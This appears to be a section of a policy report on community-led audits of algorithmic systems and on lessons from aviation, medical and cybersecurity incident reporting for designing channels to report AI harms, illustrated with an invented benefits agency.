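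Eticas's audit method has nine steps. The partners choose a system, study its context, identify everyone involved, check what information they can legally obtain, build alliances and design the audit. Then they collect data, analyse it and write recommendations that the community can use. Eticas advises them to plan early for what they will do after the audit, such as a lawsuit or a campaign with other communities, because that affects what evidence they need.

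Eticas ranks methods of collecting audit data by how much they involve communities. Experiments with real users rank highest, because community members can design the tests and carry them out. Crowdsourcing, in which people donate records of their ordinary use, ranks second. "Sock puppets" (fake accounts that imitate users), automated scraping and code review rank lower, where community members mostly advise and observe.

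The invented benefits agency shows how much the choice depends on access. Fake claims would be fraud, and the agency has not released its code, so a local charity might ask claimants to donate their suspension letters. Suppose it collects 120, of which 90 (75%) come from people whose first language is not English. In the agency's own records, this group accounts for 40% of suspensions. The charity's figure is higher perhaps because it mainly serves migrants. The letters can show that a deadline is confusing or that the same mistake keeps recurring. To calculate the suspension rate for either group, the charity would also need the agency to disclose how many people in that group claimed and were paid as normal.

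Communities may need help before they can run an audit. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which University of Washington researchers developed with civil rights groups in Seattle, helps residents recognise automated systems and question officials about them.

### Educators in Hawai'i

Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and they are adopting AI tools quickly. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts*, asked educators there what an auditing tool should do. In March 2025 they held four one-hour workshops at two public elementary schools on O'ahu, one of which teaches in Hawaiian. The 22 participants, who each received a $40 gift card, discussed AI outputs the researchers had prepared, then sketched auditing tools or drew storyboards of how they would use them.

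One output was a maths puzzle for Honolulu ten-year-olds about friends picking pineapples. Many participants found it offensive, because pineapple plantations were part of the colonisation of Hawai'i, and suggested taro instead. The arithmetic was also wrong, since one child would have to pick 4.8 pineapples. An ordinary accuracy test would catch the arithmetic error, but a corrected puzzle that still used pineapples would pass.

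The researchers grouped the educators' concerns about culture into five kinds:

- False information. One teacher found that ChatGPT had mixed up two traditional stories about Maui, a figure in Hawaiian legend.
- Shallow references, such as the pineapples.
- Western accounts of history that left out Hawaiian ones. An AI version of Captain Cook described his voyages as feats of navigation.
- Too little diversity. Generated classrooms contained only Polynesian children, although one teacher guessed that about 30% of her school's pupils were white.
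- Hawaiian culture shown as something from the past. A "modern classroom" looked to participants like one from the 1980s.

The participants wanted tools to trace sources, show which perspectives an answer included or left out, and flag harmful content. Traditional stories have several legitimate versions, so teachers wanted source tracing that, unlike the citations chatbots already provide, would show who had taught the author and who had taught that person. They also hoped pupils would learn to question answers by flagging suspect ones themselves.

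Local participants varied in their cultural knowledge. Some saw nothing wrong with the pineapples, and one group had never heard of the bamboo stamp that an image generator had drawn badly. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another group rejected the picture at once and said that new arrivals from the mainland would use it without thinking. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest sending difficult cases to people with more cultural knowledge, without leaving them all the work. Participants disagreed about who should run such a system. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide.

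The study produced designs rather than a working tool, so it cannot show how many harms such a tool would catch. The participants were also volunteers who taught young children on one island. The researchers had set out to build a general auditing tool for educators in Hawai'i, but concluded that a general approach would harm the community's interests. The teachers seldom talked about getting AI companies to improve their models. They mostly wanted to know whether a particular lesson was fit to use, or whether to use AI at all, which they could decide without a company's cooperation.

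### When companies recruit users

Some companies ask users to test their systems. Deng, Guo and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies and worked with them on designs for such audits (*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, 2023). The practitioners wanted to understand how harmful behaviour felt to users, find problems their own teams had missed, and gather evidence to persuade colleagues that fairness work was worth doing. All 12 had already tried involving users, so their companies were probably more open to it than most.

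They struggled to find testers with the relevant experience. Testers needed some guidance, but too much led them to repeat the team's blind spots. Combining the answers was also difficult, because a majority vote can hide the bias an audit is meant to find. Suppose the invented agency asks 100 claimants about its suspension letter, and 20 of them have a first language other than English, the same share as in its caseload. If all 20 find the letter unreadable and the other 80 think it is fine, the vote is four to one in favor of the letter, so the agency should report the two groups' answers separately.

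The practitioners also faced worries about bad publicity, privacy and legal trouble, as well as profit motives that worked against protecting marginalised groups. Testers face risks too. A company that recruits people for their ethnicity, disability or sexuality has to learn these details, and the designs in the study included a step for sharing testers' background information. People who search for abuse aimed at their own group also have to read it. A company can reduce both risks by collecting only the details it needs, withholding them from the product team and letting testers stop without losing pay.

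### Access, legal risk and the right to an answer

The systems that can harm people most are often the hardest for them to test. Unusually, Twitter's users could post as many pictures as they liked and see the result immediately. A benefits claimant gets one decision, cannot resubmit her claim under a different name to see what changes, and may not know anyone else whose payments have stopped.

When outsiders test a system, its owner may dispute their method. Vecchione and colleagues recount how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, found that Amazon's face recognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the product's default setting of 80%. That was a good answer because many customers never change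 the default, but only Amazon and its customers could know which settings were in use.

Testing can also break a website's rules. Elazari (2018), in *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty*, quoted Facebook's terms at the time, which banned unauthorised automated data collection, false personal details and second accounts, all ordinarily used in scraping and sock-puppet audits. Elazari called for legal safe harbours to protect researchers who test in good faith. Data donation avoids fake accounts. For example, the news organisation The Markup recruited a panel of people to install a browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. This approach needs many volunteers who trust whoever receives their data.

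Even a well-supported finding may get no answer, or only a partial one. Google announced in 2020 that it had fixed a gender bias in its translations, but in 2021 users found the same bias in other languages. TikTok users who believed that its recommendations were hiding videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour gave up waiting and boosted the videos themselves by watching and commenting on them. Claimants at the invented agency could not reverse their own suspensions. They could publish their letters and hope a newspaper took an interest, but the agency could ignore them unless a law, a court or its own complaints procedure required it to reply.

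## Incident reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have long had reporting channels that an organisation cannot ignore without leaving a record, and these are the usual models for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on all three to argue that governments should collect reports of harm from AI. Reports in each field have led to fixes, but some clear warnings were not acted on.

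### Aviation

TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, on December 1, 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but the industry had no system for telling pilots at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to provide one, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

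The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the reporting system, but the reports go to NASA, which cannot fine anyone or suspend a licence. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA realised pilots would be reluctant to confide in the agency that punishes them.

Anyone may file a report, but nearly all reports come from people who fly aircraft or work with them. Of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, 4,695 came from airline and air taxi pilots. The only category that could include passengers, "Military/Other", had 672.

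NASA's reporting form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which an analyst can use to ask questions. NASA then time-stamps the strip, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. The analyst also deletes anything in the account that could identify the people involved. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the exceptions. Names stay in reports of crimes, which go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and in reports of accidents, which go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA.

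Reporters get two protections. First, the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone, again except for crimes and accidents. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it will waive the fine or licence suspension as long as the reporter

- broke the rule inadvertently,
- filed within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it,
- has had no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years, and
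- was not involved in a crime, an accident or an event that shows a lack of competence.

The FAA can still put the violation on record. AOPA points out that a pilot can get the waiver even when filing after air traffic control has warned of a possible violation. Many airlines also run their own reporting programmes, which offer weaker protection. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the employer can generally still discipline the employee unless the report was its only source of information.

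NASA can't order fixes itself, but it sends alerts to organisations that can. It has issued about 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or one for every 280. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database, although fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Reports contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, including most flying below 10,000 feet. This is NASA's own account of its success, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

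The NTSB, which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations. Federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so its investigators can concentrate on why an accident happened and leave the courts to decide who should pay.

### The collision over the Potomac

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, or about 18 a year. Meanwhile, an automatic FAA system recorded helicopters and aeroplanes coming within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically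 of each other 390 times a month.

Those figures imply that pilots reported one encounter in 260, which overstates the problem. Controllers at the airport routinely let pilots keep each other in sight and pass quite close, so many of the 390 would have seemed normal. Aircraft on the two main helicopter routes came within 500 feet of each other 5.6 times a month, or 67 times a year. Pilots reported roughly one encounter in four by that count. Neither ratio is a proper reporting rate, because the data cover different periods and areas, but the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the definition of a close call.

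After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers went beyond filing reports and proposed moving or eliminating the helicopter route. This was never done, and members of the group recalled hearing little from senior management about why. They also asked for "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its charting rules allowed them only for movements on the ground. The automatic system flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers, who were mostly checking for rule violations, classified none of them as a near midair collision.

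Helicopter operators, who could have reduced the danger, were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures once it found out.

Some FAA staff were also afraid to speak up, and would talk to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. An NTSB investigator told the board that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Even so, controllers filed 520 reports about the airport through their own protected channel between 2011 and 2023, and told investigators they felt comfortable using it. The FAA's handling of the reports was the bigger problem. The NTSB included the agency's failure to act on recommendations in the probable cause of the accident.

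The Board then made 33 recommendations of its own to the FAA. By September 2026 it had judged 11 of the agency's 33 responses unacceptable, according to *NTSB* (Ryan, 2026). In November the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned of continued risks at the airport. An independent investigator can embarrass an agency that refuses its recommendations but cannot force the agency to adopt them.

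### Medicine

Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and patients can all report a suspected drug reaction to a national regulator. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on drugs and medical devices, and runs the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Manufacturers must pass on serious complaints. Regulators generally keep reporters' names confidential but do not offer a waiver like aviation's. Their staff look for unusual patterns in the reports, follow them up with studies, and may respond with a new warning, a recall or a withdrawal. For drugs that regulators withdrew because of adverse reactions, the median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years.

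Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median under-reporting rate was 94%. For serious reactions, the median was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals. These figures are old, and online forms may have increased reporting since.

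Multiplying the number of reports to correct for under-reporting is unreliable because nobody knows the right multiplier for a new drug. If people report 6% of reactions, the true number is about 17 times the number of reports. But the middle half of the studies had under-reporting rates between 82% and 98%, so the right multiplier could easily be 6 or 50.

Patients could fill some of the gap. A review of 21 studies, covered by The Pharmaceutical Journal, found that many patients did not know the reporting systems existed or were confused about how they worked. Those who did report often wanted to spare other patients the same experience.

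Manufacturers can also fail to pass on the reports they receive. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down into particles that users might inhale. ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* later found that the company had received more than 3,700 complaints over 11 years and had withheld most of them from the FDA, although device makers generally must report a malfunction that could cause serious injury within 30 days. Philips said it had assessed the complaints case by case, which, if true, would explain how it could have missed a pattern across them.

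### Why a count of reports is not a rate of harm

The number of reports depends on how many people use a product, how often it harms them, and how likely they are to report the harm. A change in the count could come from any of the three.

The number of aviation incident reports can change for several reasons. Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributed to fewer flights during the pandemic. When the number rose above 100,000 again in 2023, NASA called it a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but the number would also have risen if flying had become more dangerous. Reports to a smaller programme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists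 the season, better safety and lower participation as possible reasons.

Even a reliable count of users does not solve the problem. Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency opens a reporting channel that is much easier for English speakers to use.

| | First language not English | First language English |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a year | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| Suspensions | 800 | 1,200 |
| Wrongful suspensions | 200 | 120 |
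| Share of these that claimants report | 5% | 25% |
| Reports | 10 | 30 |

The model wrongly suspends 2.5% of claims in the first group and 0.375% in the second, a nearly sevenfold gap. The agency can't see this gap from the claims, suspensions and reports it has. Judging by the number of reports, English speakers seem to have three times as many problems. Reports per claim seem to differ only slightly, at 0.125% in the first group and 0.094% in the second. The agency can find the gap only by checking suspensions, for instance by having someone recheck 100 randomly chosen ones from each group. On these numbers, about 25 and 10 would turn out to be wrong.

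Report counts can also overstate harm. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports of any health problem after a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health workers had to report deaths after vaccination regardless of the cause. Some people presented the totals as deaths caused by the vaccine, without accounting for how many vaccinated people would have died anyway.

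Used properly, the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) works well as an early warning system. In 1999, its reports could not show how often a new rotavirus vaccine caused harm, but they were enough to justify a pause and a proper study. By July, VAERS had received 15 reports of infants with a dangerous bowel obstruction after vaccination, about a dozen of whom had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The CDC calculated that, with some 1.5 million doses given, chance alone would produce 14 to 16 such cases in the week after a dose. The reported count was no higher than that, but the agency knew that VAERS misses many cases, so it recommended suspending the vaccinations while it investigated. Larger studies confirmed the risk, at very roughly one extra case per 10,000 infants vaccinated, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

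### Cybersecurity

When a security researcher finds a flaw in a product, publishing it at once helps attackers, but telling only the vendor lets the vendor do nothing. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual compromise. The researcher tells the vendor privately, either directly or through a coordinator such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and stays quiet for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the vendor investigates and writes a patch. The details come out when the patch is ready or the time is up, and this deadline gives an outsider some power over a very large company. The CERT Coordination Center, a long-established coordinator, has traditionally allowed 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team made 90 days a common standard.

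Each published flaw then gets a standard name under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) compares this system with the AI Incident Database. A shared name helps everyone who uses the product check whether they have the same problem. Without one, 20 agencies that bought the same benefits model could describe the same fault in 20 ways, and each might think it was the only one affected.

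Security researchers face legal risks similar to those of outsiders who audit a website without permission. Many companies promise not to sue researchers who follow their disclosure policies, and since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime statute. People who test AI models for harms other than security flaws have fewer such protections. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI companies' terms often prohibit this research, and that over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour.

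The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre gave software makers time to prepare patches before the flaws became public. These were flaws in processors that could let one program read another's secrets, and Google researchers reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The embargo lasted seven months, until the news broke on January 3, 2018, six days earlier than planned. By then the makers of the main operating systems had patches out or nearly ready, which dealt with Meltdown but only partly with Spectre. During the embargo, Intel did not tell the US government's cybersecurity centre, which had good reason to know about the flaws.

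Organizations do not always install a fix after it is published. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a widely used web framework, released a patch for a serious flaw, and the US government issued a warning the next day. The reporting worked, in that the credit agency Equifax received the warning, but the company failed to patch one of its systems. Attackers got in that May and took data on about 147 million people.

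An agency that buys an AI model, much like Equifax, relies on software that someone else built. Bommasani and colleagues want reports about a model to reach everyone in its supply chain, partly because models from different developers can share a weakness. For example, a prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards may work on others. Whoever sends these reports should also ask the recipients what they did about them.

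Embargoes make less sense for many AI harms. They are meant to keep a flaw from attackers, so they suit cases like a prompt that makes a chatbot give instructions for a weapon. But attackers gain nothing from learning that a benefits model wrongly suspends people who misread a letter. A 90-day embargo on that finding would protect the agency's reputation while claimants missed three rent payments.

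### What changes when the reporter is a claimant

Pilots who descend too early will often realise it, because they know the altitude they should have held, and ASRS gives them a form written for their job. A doctor may not be sure that a drug caused a rash, but knows which drug the patient took. A claimant at the hypothetical agency knows only that her payments have stopped, so she has no reason to use a reporting channel labelled "AI incidents".

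Homendy's testimony cites research that found pilots fail to report because reporting takes effort, they fear the consequences, and they doubt anything will change. These reasons all apply to the claimant, probably more strongly. She may be filling in the form in a second language, the agency controls her income, and she has never seen a report change anything.

The closest equivalents of pilots and nurses are the people who see many claimants, such as caseworkers and charity advisers. An adviser who has helped with 30 suspensions can notice that people keep missing the same deadline. Advisers don't see people who never ask for help, so their reports supplement claimants' own.

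Removing names causes a difficulty that aviation rarely has. A pilot who reports a near miss wants only a receipt, but a claimant wants her money, and the agency cannot pay someone it cannot identify. A sensible arrangement is for the team handling her case to keep the named report and send a copy without names to whoever looks for patterns. Removing names may not be enough to protect people in small groups. If only three people in a town speak a language, naming the language may identify them.

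Records that don't depend on anyone filing a report can help with under-reporting, as they did in Washington, though too late. The agency could track the suspension rate for each group and the share of suspensions it reverses on appeal. But reversals depend on people appealing. Reviewers can also miss a problem by asking the wrong question of good data, as happened with the 874 flagged events near Reagan National.

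Bommasani and colleagues suggest making reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. They warn that even compulsory systems suffer from under-reporting, and that somebody has to pay staff to read the reports. Administering and reviewing compulsory reports at CISA is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. They also recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because too many irrelevant reports can obscure the important ones. This is in tension with one of the main benefits they claim for reporting, that it can reveal harms nobody anticipated. The tension is manageable if the narrow definition applies only to what developers must report. Claimants should be able to report anything, since they are the most likely to bring unanticipated harms to light.

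### Should reporting protect people from blame?

Advocates of separating reporting from liability argue that people who expect punishment will hide their mistakes, so nobody learns from them. They usually cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which is popular and protects reporters. But the number of reports cannot show how many would not have been filed without its waiver of penalties, because people also report out of professional duty or annoyance.

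Other evidence suggests that protection from punishment is not enough alone. NTSB investigators found that the Army helicopter brigade had a generally non-punitive atmosphere and that staff were comfortable raising concerns with their superiors, yet its pilots had filed no formal hazard reports in the year before the collision. Controllers did file reports, but the FAA failed to act on them. Immunity can remove one reason not to report, but people also need an easy form and some sign that reporting leads to change.

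An opposing concern is that immunity shields those responsible. AVweb's *ASRS* describes the FAA's waiver as a possible "get-out-of-jail free card", but the waiver is fairly limited. It covers only the FAA's own penalties and excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. It would not stop an injured passenger from suing.

A company reporting harm from its own AI system differs from a pilot admitting a slip, because the company may have chosen to release the system, earned money from it and known about the risk. Suppose a caseworker at the invented agency suspends the wrong claim after misreading the model's score, and reports it the same day. Protecting her from punishment does little harm, and her report may reveal that the screen is confusing. Now suppose her manager saw that one group's suspension rate was 10% and the other's 3.75%, and left the model running for a year without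 checking why. A late report should not excuse that decision. The FAA's distinction between inadvertent and deliberate violations works quite well here, as long as the agency using the model does not apply it to itself.

I expect most disagreement to be about whether the facts can be proved without the report. In aviation they often can. A pilot's report is off limits to the FAA, but the agency can still use radar data and recordings of radio calls to establish what happened. With AI, the organisation that ran the system may hold the only logs. If the law protected its report and everything connected with it, an injured person could be left with no evidence. Protection for AI reports should therefore cover the person who reports and perhaps the report itself, but never the underlying logs, test results and decisions, which the organisation should have to keep.

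Confidentiality can also hide a pattern from the public. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, point out that financial firms report AI trading failures privately to regulators, so public databases miss them. There can be good reasons for this, such as avoiding market panic. Regulators could still publish the number of reports they received, the kinds of harm described and the firms' responses.

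Finally, a rule that keeps reports out of legal proceedings should not stop people who were harmed from using their own reports. ASRS protects pilots from having their reports used against them, but a claimant may need to use hers, because a dated report that her payments had stopped could be her best evidence on appeal.

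## Setting up a channel for reports of harm

A claimant can have a dated report only if the agency gave her somewhere to file one. Few ready-made tools exist for building that channel. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 tools for AI audits, of which only 45 were for discovering harms, such as intake forms, hotlines and incident databases. The 35 practitioners they interviewed often adapted existing tools or built their own.

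### Telling people that a system judged them

People cannot report a system they don't know about. The invented agency could mention its model on the application form, in the suspension letter or in a public register. The form would reach everyone who claims, but months before anything went wrong, and most would forget it. The letter would reach only the claimants in the 2,000 suspension cases, but on the day they need to know. A register would help journalists and charity advisers, but few claimants would look at it. The letter matters most, but the other two cost so little that the agency may as well do all three.

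The letter should explain that a computer model scored the claim, whether a person checked the result, what information the model used and how to challenge the decision. The agency may worry that this helps fraudsters, and it could if the letter gave the weight of each variable, but telling a claimant that the model compared her declared income with her tax record reveals very little.

Even when people have been clearly told that a model is used, the channel has to accept reports like "my money stopped and I don't know why", and the agency has to check itself whether the model was involved.

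### Who may report

The agency could limit the channel to the model's users, who in this case are the agency's own caseworkers. It would then get fewer irrelevant reports and more precise ones, but no reports from the people whose payments stop.

Evidence from other fields supports letting more people report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and airliners. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. In a study of an emergency department, staff identified most new incidents, but patients and their families also helped identify some.

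*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Partly because people had reported them, many of the generative AI incidents first went to the wrong team, and they took longer to deal with (1.12 units of time on average, against 0.65). A channel therefore needs someone who knows where each report should go.

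The 38.3% does not measure how often people notice that AI has harmed them. About half of the incidents were drops in performance, and over a third were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid outputs from a model, the category closest to a wrongful suspension. A claimant also may not know that the model exists, whereas people who run or use a cloud service know when it is down.

A channel open to everyone can have different forms for different groups. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, while the US drug regulator has one main system with different forms for different reporters. An agency with 40,000 claims a year needs only one inbox, with a short form for claimants and advisers and a longer one for staff.

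### Who receives the reports

The agency is the obvious recipient for reports of harm because it holds the records and can restart a payment the same day. But it also has the most to lose from a pattern of complaints, so it could quietly treat each one as an isolated mistake.

An auditor has less reason to do that and can use the reports to decide what to test. But the auditor cannot pay anyone, and reports that arrive after the contract ends may go unread. A regulator can demand documents and compare several agencies that use the same model, but it may be slow, and staff will be reluctant to confide in a body that can fine their employer. An independent body, such as an ombudsman or a charity, may be easier to trust and freer to publish what it learns, but it often cannot make the agency answer.

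The choice depends partly on what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes between learning from past incidents and holding organisations responsible for them. Few systems do both, because fines discourage the candid reports that learning requires. The paper suggests that governments may need a separate system for each.

A claimant should be able to send a report to one address without having to understand who else needs it. The recipient can send copies to everyone else. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains a similar system that the EU recently built for security flaws. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in a digital product files one notification on a shared platform. The notification goes to the national response team, to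 the teams in other EU countries where the product is available, and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

At the hypothetical agency, the claims team could keep the named report while the auditor gets a copy without the name. The copy should go out automatically on the day the report arrives, before anyone at the agency decides whether it is important. The agency could also send its regulator the report totals for each group of claimants every quarter.

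### Names, languages and fear of reprisal

A channel can publish reporters' names, keep them confidential or never collect them. Publishing names suits campaigners who want to be quoted, but it suits very few claimants. Confidentiality is the best default for people who want their payments restarted.

Some people will only report anonymously, and the agency should let them. The investigator will often have questions, and a receipt number lets the reporter read and answer them without giving a name. Anonymous reporting already exists at large AI companies. For example, Sidhu and colleagues note that Microsoft's portal for security researchers accepts anonymous reports.

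Reprisals can be unintentional. A caseworker who sees a complaint in a claimant's file may check that person's next claim more closely. The agency should therefore keep reports out of claim files and tell claimants that it does. It can also check whether it is keeping this promise by comparing how often it investigates people who complained with how often it investigates people who were suspended and did not complain. If only a few dozen people complain each year, this comparison will reveal only large differences, so the agency should combine several years of data. Caseworkers who report their own mistakes need protection too, as do pilots who report theirs.

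An online form in English is the cheapest option and produces the tidiest data, but it suits the people who already complain most. The agency records claimants' first languages, so it can start by translating the letter and the form into the most common ones. It could offer a phone line with interpreters for speakers of other languages. It could also enclose a paper form and a prepaid envelope with the suspension letter, and let charity advisers and counter staff write down claimants' spoken accounts. New York City takes complaints about hiring software through its general 311 phone line, which is easy to remember but relies on operators recognising the subject.

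Whoever translates a report should keep the original words beside the translation, so that someone else can check it later.

### What the reporter hears back

Every reporter should get a receipt with a number and a date on the same day. After that, the invented agency could set itself these limits, unless the law sets shorter ones:

- Within one working day, a person reads the report and looks for anything urgent, such as a claimant with no money for food.
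- Within three working days, someone decides whether to restart the payment while the agency investigates.
- Within 15 working days, the reporter gets an answer, or a reason for the delay and a new date.

The last limit is 15 working days because rent is usually due monthly. A claimant who waits 30 days for an answer may already have missed a payment. The agency should be able to keep up this pace, since 60 complaints a year is little more than one a week.

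When the agency answers a report of harm, it should tell the person who made the report what it found, what it changed, whether it looked for other people with the same problem, and where to go if they disagree with the answer. The agency could also publish each year how many reports it received, how long it took to answer them and what it did as a result.

### Three official forms

Three bodies have drafted forms or lists of questions for AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's 29 criteria. The OECD began with 88 criteria from four existing frameworks, kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of those frameworks and added 19. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contains a list mainly for organisations that the law would require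 to report. Companies that supply high-risk systems, which the EU's AI Act calls providers, would use the European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), to report to national authorities.

| | OECD | CSET | European Commission (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Seven types; severity from "hazard" to "disaster" | The same seven types; seven severity factors, including duration and whether anyone can put it right | Eight tick boxes, including death, harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights duties |
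| Cause | How the AI was involved, such as direct cause or human error; optional questions on data and model | Technical factors and other factors, listed separately | One text box at first; root causes in the final report |
| System | Name, version, task and level of autonomy, all optional | Developers' documents on the system, model and training data | Registration and serial numbers, software version |
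| People affected | Groups such as children or workers; how many | Users or non-users; whether one group suffered more | Estimated number of users |

Of the three forms, only the OECD's lets a reporter tick "I am an affected stakeholder". A claimant would still find it hard to complete. Seven of its 29 criteria are compulsory, including supporting material and how the AI system was related to the incident. She could attach her letter as supporting material, but she has no way of knowing whether the model was a "direct cause" or a "contributing factor". The questions about who was affected are optional.

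CSET's list would be the most useful for investigating the invented agency, because it covers non-users and whether a harm fell disproportionately on one group. It also requires the most technical paperwork. Dixon and Frase accept that members of the public may need a shorter version with only essentials, such as what happened, which system was involved and the circumstances.

The Commission's form has a field for the number of "users affected", which leaves a serious gap for public services. The model's users at the invented agency are caseworkers, so an official who took the field literally could enter zero after the model had wrongly stopped hundreds of payments. The provider normally fills in the form, yet it also has fields for the name and home address of whoever first reported the incident. A claimant who doesn't want the company that built the model to know who she is should know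 about these fields before she reports.

The Commission may still change the form. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, the European Commission (2025) invited comments on it and said it was seeking alignment with the OECD's framework. The form could usefully include the OECD's wider range of affected groups.

Sidhu and colleagues compared the same three forms and found that dates are a problem too. An incident's "end date" on the Commission's form could mean the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If the invented agency repaired its model in March and repaid people in June, either month would be a reasonable answer. Their own template has separate fields for the number of users and non-users affected, and reporters can mark each number as known, estimated or unknown. But it requires the model's name and version, so it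 would not suit most claimants either. They acknowledge there has been little work on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report.

### A form that a claimant could complete

A claimant knows what happened to her, and the agency can find out the rest. The draft below divides the work accordingly.

| The claimant answers | The investigator fills in later |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Type of harm; incident or near miss |
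| When did it start? A rough date is fine. | Exact dates of the decision, the repair and the repayment |
| Do you have a letter or reference number? A photo will do. | Model version, inputs, score, and who approved the decision |
| Was a computer involved? Yes / No / Don't know | Whether the model contributed, and how |
| What has this done to you or your family? | Severity, and how long the harm lasted |
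| Is anything urgent, such as food, rent or medicine? | Triage level and the name of the person responsible |
| Do you know of anyone else with this problem? | Number of users and non-users affected, by group |
| What would put it right? | Remedy offered, and to whom |
| How can we reach you, and in which language? You can leave this blank. | Receipt number and dates of replies |

Only the first question needs an answer. "Don't know" is an acceptable answer to the question about a computer, and the agency should not send reports with that answer to a separate queue. The investigator should mark each entry in the right-hand column as known, estimated or unknown, as Sidhu and colleagues suggest, so that the final report does not present a guess from the first week as fact.

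Claimants filling in the form do not have to provide evidence that the agency already holds. Before using the form, the agency should test it with a few claimants, including some who complete it by phone through an interpreter. If a question has to be explained twice, the agency should probably rewrite it.

### Compulsory, voluntary and hybrid reporting

A single agency can choose whose reports to accept, but only a government can require other organisations to report. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET distinguishes three kinds of reporting to an outside body. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires organisations to report certain incidents. Under voluntary reporting, individuals and groups may report, often following set guidelines. Under "citizen reporting", the public, journalists and watchdogs report incidents.

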